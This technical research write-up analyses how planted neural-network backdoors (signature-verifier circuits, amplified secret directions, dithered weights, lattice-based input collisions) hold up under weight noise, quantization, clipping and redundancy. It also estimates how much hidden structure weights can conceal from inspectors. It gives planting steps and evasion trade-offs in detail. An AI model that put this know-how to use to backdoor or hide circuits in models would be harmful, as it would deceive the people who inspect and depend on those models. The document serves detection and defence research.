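Redundancy makes the clean model even less natural. Making nine copies of every neuron in a 27-billion-parameter network and connecting all the copies produces a network with about 2.2 trillion weights. An honest developer would need a good reason to do this. One possible reason is that an obfuscated network runs on exact gates and, without redundancy, might stop working after rounding or weight noise.

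Choudhary and colleagues compare their backdoored classifier with a clean model much closer to ordinary practice, the original classifier with Gaussian noise added to its weights. Under a condition on the classifier's margins, the noisy version gives the same answers as the original, so they argue that a sound detector shouldn't flag it. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from this noisy version is at least as hard as a statistical problem called sparse PCA, which researchers believe has no efficient solution in the relevant range. The proof doesn't cover an inspector who has the original weights or who finds the added noise itself suspicious.

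A signature verifier beside an ordinary host has no such guarantee. The natural clean model is the host without the verifier, and an inspector may be able to tell the two apart even without redundancy. If honest developers commonly included similar circuits, such as the watermark that Ngo and colleagues built on a signature verifier, finding a redundant verifier would not be enough to show that a model had a backdoor. The inspector would have to work out what the circuit was for.

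### An analogy from covert communication

A result about hidden radio messages gives a rough idea of how much an attacker could hide in ordinary weights. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2013), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved that a sender who shares a secret with the receiver can send on the order of √n bits in n uses of a channel with Gaussian noise without an observer noticing. If the sender tries to send substantially more as n grows, either the observer detects the signal or the receiver cannot read it reliably.

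The square root comes from the way random noise averages out. A signal slightly increases the average power that the observer measures. Over n uses, this increase adds up in proportion to n, while random fluctuations in the total grow only as √n. To stay hidden, the sender has to reduce the signal's power per use in proportion to 1/√n. The number of bits per use falls by the same factor, so the total number of bits grows as √n.

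Suppose a network's 10 billion weights are independent Gaussian noise (so √n is 100,000), and an attacker hides information by changing each one slightly. If no detector may have an advantage above 0.1, a standard bound limits the average change to about 0.17% of a weight's standard deviation. The weights can then carry about 20,000 hidden bits. This is enough for the public key of many signature schemes, but describing the toy circuit's wiring takes about 5 million bits, or 17 for each of its 300,000 connections.

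The attacker could instead change a few weights by a larger amount. Under the same bound, they could move about 27,000 randomly chosen weights up or down by a full standard deviation. A similar calculation shows how large the host would have to be to hide the toy circuit's weights this way:

| Lines per bundle | Weights in the toy circuit | Weights needed in the host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 1.2 trillion |
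| 3 | 2.7 million | 99 trillion |
| 9 | 24 million | 8,000 trillion |

Using r lines per bundle multiplies the circuit's weights by r², so the host has to grow by a factor of r⁴. If the analogy held, an attacker who wanted to add redundancy and stay hidden from every possible test would need a much larger host.

But trained weights are not independent noise with a known distribution. Inspectors can use the relationships between weights to find changes that the calculation doesn't account for. On the other hand, they don't know exactly how much the weights of a clean model should vary. If they are unsure of the variance by 1%, an attacker could increase it by 1% without being detectable from the variance alone. In the radio model, that would allow about 72 million hidden bits in 10 billion weights, and the number would grow in proportion to n instead of √n.

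A hidden circuit also differs from a radio message because it has to compute. A radio receiver can combine all n measurements on a reliable computer, using a secret that the observer doesn't have. The circuit has to run on the network's own noisy neurons, and an inspector can read everything it uses. Changes of 0.17% of a standard deviation are far too small to control an individual gate. Larger changes have to form connected gates and bundles, so the calculation's assumption that they are in random places doesn't hold.

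These differences mostly help the inspector, but limits on the inspector's computing power help the attacker. The square-root law covers every possible detector, including those too slow to run in practice. The methods of Goldwasser et al. and Choudhary et al. rely on problems that are solvable in principle but seem to take too long to solve in practice. An attacker who only has to evade efficient tests might therefore be able to hide more than the law suggests.

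### Does noise tolerance have to be visible?

Neither the undetectability proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues and Kalavasis and colleagues nor the theorems on noisy gates since von Neumann give a formula for how much easier a circuit becomes to detect as it tolerates more noise. The proofs don't require the backdoor to survive weight noise, and the theorems don't involve an inspector. For bundles, the correlation between copies directly links noise tolerance to detectability, because copies that rarely err must nearly always agree. A circuit that used a different code might avoid that correlation, but it would still have to decode its result into a single output that can override the host network.

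## How have planted backdoors fared under weight noise and quantization?

The margin formula predicts how much weight noise will break an exact circuit. Ngo and colleagues didn't test this prediction, because they left the signature verifier's weights unchanged. Eggen and colleagues describe another exact design, by Draguns and colleagues (2024), who compiled cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. No efficient attacker can find an input that triggers this backdoor, even with access to all the weights, although it isn't fully white-box undetectable. If its gates compute exact bits, weight noise beyond their margins should break them too.

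Eggen and colleagues ran their noise tests on their own backdoor. It hides a special direction among the weights instead of an exact circuit, as do two other designs from 2026.

### Too much or too little variance

A neuron with n inputs has n weights, which define a point in n-dimensional space. If the weights in a layer are independent Gaussian numbers, the points for all its neurons form a round cloud, with the same variance in every direction. One of Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoors stretches this cloud along a secret direction. The clean weights have covariance I, the identity matrix, and the backdoored ones have covariance:

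I + θvvᵀ

Here v is a secret vector of length 1 with few nonzero entries, and θ is the extra variance along it. The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding a multiple of v to the input. The neurons respond more strongly to this change than to others of the same size, which can change the network's classification.

Independent weight noise with standard deviation s adds s² to the variance in every direction. With θ = 1 and s = 0.1, the variance rises from 2 to 2.01 along v and from 1 to 1.01 elsewhere, so the ratio between them falls only from 2 to about 1.99.

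The trigger's effect also comes from many weights. Suppose the trigger changes 1,000 of a neuron's inputs by 1 each, always in the direction that increases the total, and each weight is 0.05 in size. The total rises by 50. Noise as large as the weights (s = 0.05) typically changes that rise by only 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6. A bundle is reliable for the same reason, but an attacker has to build bundles, whereas many ordinary neurons already have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

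*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* instead hides a direction in which the weights have almost no variance. Noise of s = 0.1 raises that variance from nearly 0 to 0.01, which is a large relative change, while the same noise barely affects a direction with high variance.

### Noise tests on image classifiers

Eggen and colleagues adapted the stretched direction to trained networks. They used ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, or ViT, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. They planted the backdoor as follows:

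1. Before training, they added a layer just before the output layer, with 512 neurons in ResNet18 and 768 in the ViT.
2. After training, they chose a source class and a target class and found the direction that best separated the two in the added layer's outputs. They kept only the largest entries of this direction.
3. They multiplied the layer's weights by a matrix that increased the variance along the direction.
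4. They merged the layer into the output layer, which restored the original architecture.
5. They searched for a faint pattern that, when added to images of the source class, pushed the layer's output along the direction.

Any network that can tell two classes apart must already have a direction that separates them. The attack amplifies this direction instead of adding a new one, so a defender can't easily remove it without harming the classifier.

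The amplification may be large, because the extra variance θ was 0.1. If the layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.03, which is plausible for 512 inputs, their variance along the direction rises from 0.0009 to 0.1009, more than a hundredfold.

The tests used everyday objects from CIFAR-10 and three medical image sets showing blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. Each result averages ten training runs, with noise limited to levels that reduced accuracy on clean images by at most 5%. The table gives the share of triggered images that the network assigned to the target class. The last row averages all 16 combinations of network and classes.

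| Network | Source → target | Clean network | Backdoored network | Backdoored, after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ship → truck | 33% | 93% | 85% |
| ResNet18 | Basophil → eosinophil | 19% | 96% | 89% |
| ResNet18 | Erythroblast → basophil | 49% | 90% | 55% |
| ViT | Basophil → eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 93% |
| ViT | Lymphocyte → monocyte | 25% | 98% | 71% |
| ViT | Basal cell carcinoma → melanoma | 88% | 99% | 74% |
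| Both | Average of all 16 | 53% | 93% | 83% |

The trigger often works on a clean network too, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the 83%. On average, the backdoor adds 40 percentage points to the success rate before noise and about 30 afterwards. For erythroblasts, a type of blood cell, noise removes nearly all of the gain. The comparison is imperfect because the clean networks had no added noise. Noise might have made the trigger less effective on them too, which would explain why the carcinoma result fell below its clean baseline.

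Planting the backdoor also reduced accuracy in some networks. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 94% to 89% in one of the CIFAR-10 cases and from 93% to 84% in one of the tissue cases, before anyone added noise. A client who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop. The noise then lowered accuracy by slightly more than the intended 5% in a few cases. In both skin-lesion tests of the ViT, for example, accuracy fell from 76% to 69%.

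The published tables don't list the noise level each network reached, so they don't show whether the 100,000-gate toy circuit would have survived the same noise.

An attacker who expects more noise can increase θ. With ResNet18 and the basophil trigger, the backdoor's success rate before noise was 24% at θ = 0.01, 88% at 0.025 and 97% at 0.1. At θ = 0.5 it was almost 100%, but the network's accuracy dropped from 98% to 92%. At θ = 1, accuracy was 81%. A larger θ should also make the backdoor easier to detect.

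Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable but don't prove it. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof requires a random direction and weights with a known distribution. In Eggen and colleagues' backdoor, the direction separates two classes, so an inspector can estimate it, and nobody knows the exact distribution of trained weights. They expect the direction to be hard to distinguish from the many other strong directions in an ordinary trained network, and they assume that the client can't train clean networks for comparison.

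### Clipping before adding noise

Eggen and colleagues also tried clipping, which replaces every weight above a set size with that size. Clipping weakened one ResNet18 backdoor much more than noise did. Its success rate for tissue images of lymphocytes fell from 88% to 35%, compared with 68% after noise.

Clipping could be more useful against an exact circuit whose designer relied on large weights. Multiplying the toy circuit's weights by 5.25 protected it from absolute noise of s = 0.5. If the circuit's original weights equaled one standard deviation of the host's weights, a defender could clip all weights at four standard deviations. This would change very few of the host's weights if they follow a normal distribution, but it would reduce the circuit's weights from 5.25 to 4. The same noise would then make each majority gate wrong on about 0.003% of split votes, or about three gates in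 100,000. If every vote were split, the circuit would have only a 4% chance of working without an error. The defender wouldn't need to know where the circuit is, but the host must still tolerate the noise.

### Noise as camouflage

Choudhary and colleagues use weight noise to hide their backdoor. They modify only the fully connected layers at the end of an image classifier. In each layer they choose a random direction v with few nonzero entries, then change some of the neurons' weights from w to:

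w + η + ξv

Here η is dither, meaning independent Gaussian noise in every weight, and ξ is a random number that sets how strongly the neuron reacts to v. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes the input to the first of these layers along that layer's secret direction. Neurons with large positive values of ξ respond and pass the signal on to the next layer's direction. In the last layer, the neuron for the attacker's target class gets the largest ξ.

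The dither hides the signal better when the ratio σ²/τ² is smaller, where σ is the standard deviation of ξ and τ is that of the dither. A defender who adds noise with standard deviation s lowers the ratio to σ²/(τ² + s²), which makes this backdoor harder to find.

It also does limited damage to the signal. Suppose 22 neurons carry the signal, each with ξ = 2τ. Averaging over them gives a signal of 2τ, with an error from the dither of about τ/√22, or 0.21τ. If the defender adds as much noise as the attacker did, the error rises only to 0.30τ. This calculation ignores the ReLUs and the noise in other neurons, but it shows why the backdoor should weaken gradually.

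The success rates were measured on networks that already contained the dither. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time on a ViT and 93.5% on ResNet-18. On traffic signs, it worked only 70.8% and 60.8% of the time, with large differences between runs. These results are weak evidence of noise tolerance because the dither is mild. On its own, it changed average accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the host networks could probably have tolerated much more dither.

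Further training is a more serious threat to this backdoor, but an unpredictable one. Choudhary and colleagues trained the modified layers for 20 epochs on a small set of clean images, equal to 1% of the training set:

| Images | Network | Trigger success before | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 99.5% | above 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% |
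| House numbers | ConvNet | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| Traffic signs | ViT | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The signature verifier has the opposite strengths, since weight noise can break it but further training leaves it unchanged.

Choudhary and colleagues' undetectability proof uses the original classifier plus dither as its clean model. Eggen and colleagues object that training doesn't naturally produce such a model. They also point out that the proof assumes ReLUs, while many modern networks use other activation functions. If clients routinely added weight noise to the models they received, the first objection would be much weaker, because noisy weights would then be normal.

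In the house-number experiments, the dithered ResNet-18 averaged 94.3% accuracy, while the backdoored one averaged only 85.2%. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and a cutoff at 93% would probably separate most of these backdoored networks from the clean ones. The theorem describes what happens as the layers become very wide, so these results don't contradict it, but its guarantee may not apply at the sizes tested.

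### When a backdoor needs precise weights

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes a backdoor that lets an attacker change an input substantially while leaving the network's output almost the same. The attacker could use it to make a security system treat two very different inputs as equivalent.

The method applies to networks that begin with a random matrix A, which turns n input numbers into m outputs, with m much smaller than n. Training leaves this matrix alone. The inputs are whole numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The attacker chooses a secret vector z whose n entries are all 1 or −1, then draws each row of A at random under the condition that its product with z is almost zero. For any input x:

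A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

Adding z would typically move the first layer's output by √(nm), but the planted condition can make this distance about 2^(n/m) times smaller. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody without z can efficiently find collisions this close. The planted matrix is also hard to recognise, even with unlimited computing power. It lacks variance in only one of n directions, so no test can detect it with an advantage much larger than √(m/n).

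The effect of weight noise follows from a short calculation, which the paper's experiments don't test. If the noise changes A to A + E, adding z moves the output by Az + Ez. Each entry of Ez is a sum of n independent errors, so it has a standard deviation of s√n. With m entries, the typical length of Ez is:

s|z|√m = s√(nm)

Noise therefore separates the two outputs by a fraction s of the distance that an unplanted matrix with weights of standard deviation 1 would give. After noise, the outputs can't be much closer than this, however carefully the attacker plants the collision. With n/m = 30, planting can reduce the distance by a factor of about a billion, but after 1% noise the factor is only about 100. Noise in the later layers matters much less, because two nearly equal inputs to those layers still produce nearly equal outputs.

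The paper's search experiments show how large the loss could be. For a matrix with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted collision had a length of 1.6 × 10^(−10), while the best search without the secret reached 0.03. These figures are consistent with weights that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the calculated effect of noise and rounding, assuming that rounding errors are independent and that the search still reaches 0.03.

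| First-layer weights | Distance between the two outputs | Attacker's advantage over the search |
|---|---|---|
| As planted | 1.6 × 10^(−10) | About 190 million times |
| 32-bit floating-point numbers | 8 × 10^(−8) | About 400,000 times |
| 16-bit floating-point numbers | 0.0007 | About 45 times |
| Noise of 0.1% of a standard deviation | 0.003 | About 10 times |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 0.024 | About 1.2 times |
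| Noise of 1% of a standard deviation | 0.03 | None |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.44 | None |

Even storing the weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers makes the collision about 500 times worse. However, the undetectability theorem only covers distances down to roughly 0.003 at this size, ignoring constant factors, and the collision planted in this experiment was much closer. At a distance of 0.003, noise would have to reach about 0.1% to matter.

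Weaker collisions tolerate more noise. The paper's demonstration with pictures of clothing used 784 inputs and 256 outputs. At that ratio, the theorem supports collisions only about eight times closer than usual, so noise would have to exceed about 12% of a standard deviation to become the larger source of error.

Redundancy wouldn't help the attacker much. An attacker could repeat each row of A and average the copies, but making the collision 1,000 times closer would take a million copies of every row, which would be easy to spot. A restoring stage can't clean up the result either, because later layers need the continuous values of Ax, not bits.

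Rounding is easier to plan for than noise. An attacker who knows the rounding method could choose a matrix whose entries are already permitted values and whose product with z is exactly zero. Rounding would then leave the collision intact. The existing undetectability proof covers only Gaussian matrices, so the attacker would need a new proof.

### Rounding a signal spread over many weights

Eggen and colleagues didn't test quantization, but its effect on a stretched direction is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose the largest weight in a group is four standard deviations from zero. Rounding to whole-number multiples of the group's scale then causes a typical error of about 0.9% of a standard deviation at 8 bits and 16% at 4 bits.

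In the earlier example, a trigger raised a neuron's total by 50 through 1,000 weights of size 0.05. If 0.05 is also the standard deviation of the weights, independent 4-bit rounding errors would typically change the total by about 0.3. Even if every error reduced the trigger's effect as much as possible, the total would still rise by about 36.

Changes smaller than the gap between two permitted values can survive rounding. If a backdoor shifts many weights by a tenth of that gap, most round to the same value as before, but about one in ten rounds to the next value, so the average shift stays about the same. This happens because ordinary weights lie at irregular positions between the permitted values, and Choudhary and colleagues' dither makes those positions even more irregular.

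A backdoor learned from mislabelled training examples should usually survive 8-bit rounding for the same reasons, if it involves many weights. Its survival at 4 bits is less certain. Eggen and colleagues note that many methods for removing backdoors exploit the fact that the backdoor often sits in a few neurons, where rounding errors have less chance to cancel.

### What an attacker gives up

The designs that hide a direction give up much of the control over triggers that the signature backdoor offers its owner:

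| Backdoor | Expected effect of moderate weight noise | Can an outsider find a trigger? | Can someone who sees a trigger reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature verifier without redundancy | Fails once gates exceed their margins | No, if signatures are secure | No |
| Eggen and colleagues | Weakens gradually, as measured | Often | Yes, on the same source class |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Weakens gradually, by calculation | Not ruled out by the proof | Yes |
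| Collisions from a secret vector | Loses most of its precision, by calculation | Not one of similar strength, if lattice problems are hard | Yes |

Eggen and colleagues' trigger works on clean networks about half the time, so an outsider may be able to make a similar one without finding the backdoor. Both this trigger and Choudhary and colleagues' add the same pattern to every image the attack covers, so someone with the original and the altered image can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference. The same subtraction reveals z in the collision backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* suggests that an owner who uses the backdoor to prove ownership of a model could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they know z without revealing it.

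Even a backdoor that is provably hard to detect may give its owner little extra power. Goldwasser and colleagues describe another white-box backdoor, which relies on a lattice problem called continuous learning with errors. An outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs for the backdoored network than the backdoor provides.

A backdoor that fails gradually is also easier to forge. If a network responds more strongly as an input moves along a hidden direction, small errors in the weights only weaken the response, but a gradient search can follow that response towards a working trigger. A signature check rejects a nearly valid signature just as it rejects a random one, so a gradient search has nothing to follow. This strictness protects the check from forgery but also makes it fragile. Bundles could make it more robust without making forgery easier, because they correct wrong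 bits inside the circuit without making it accept nearly valid signatures.
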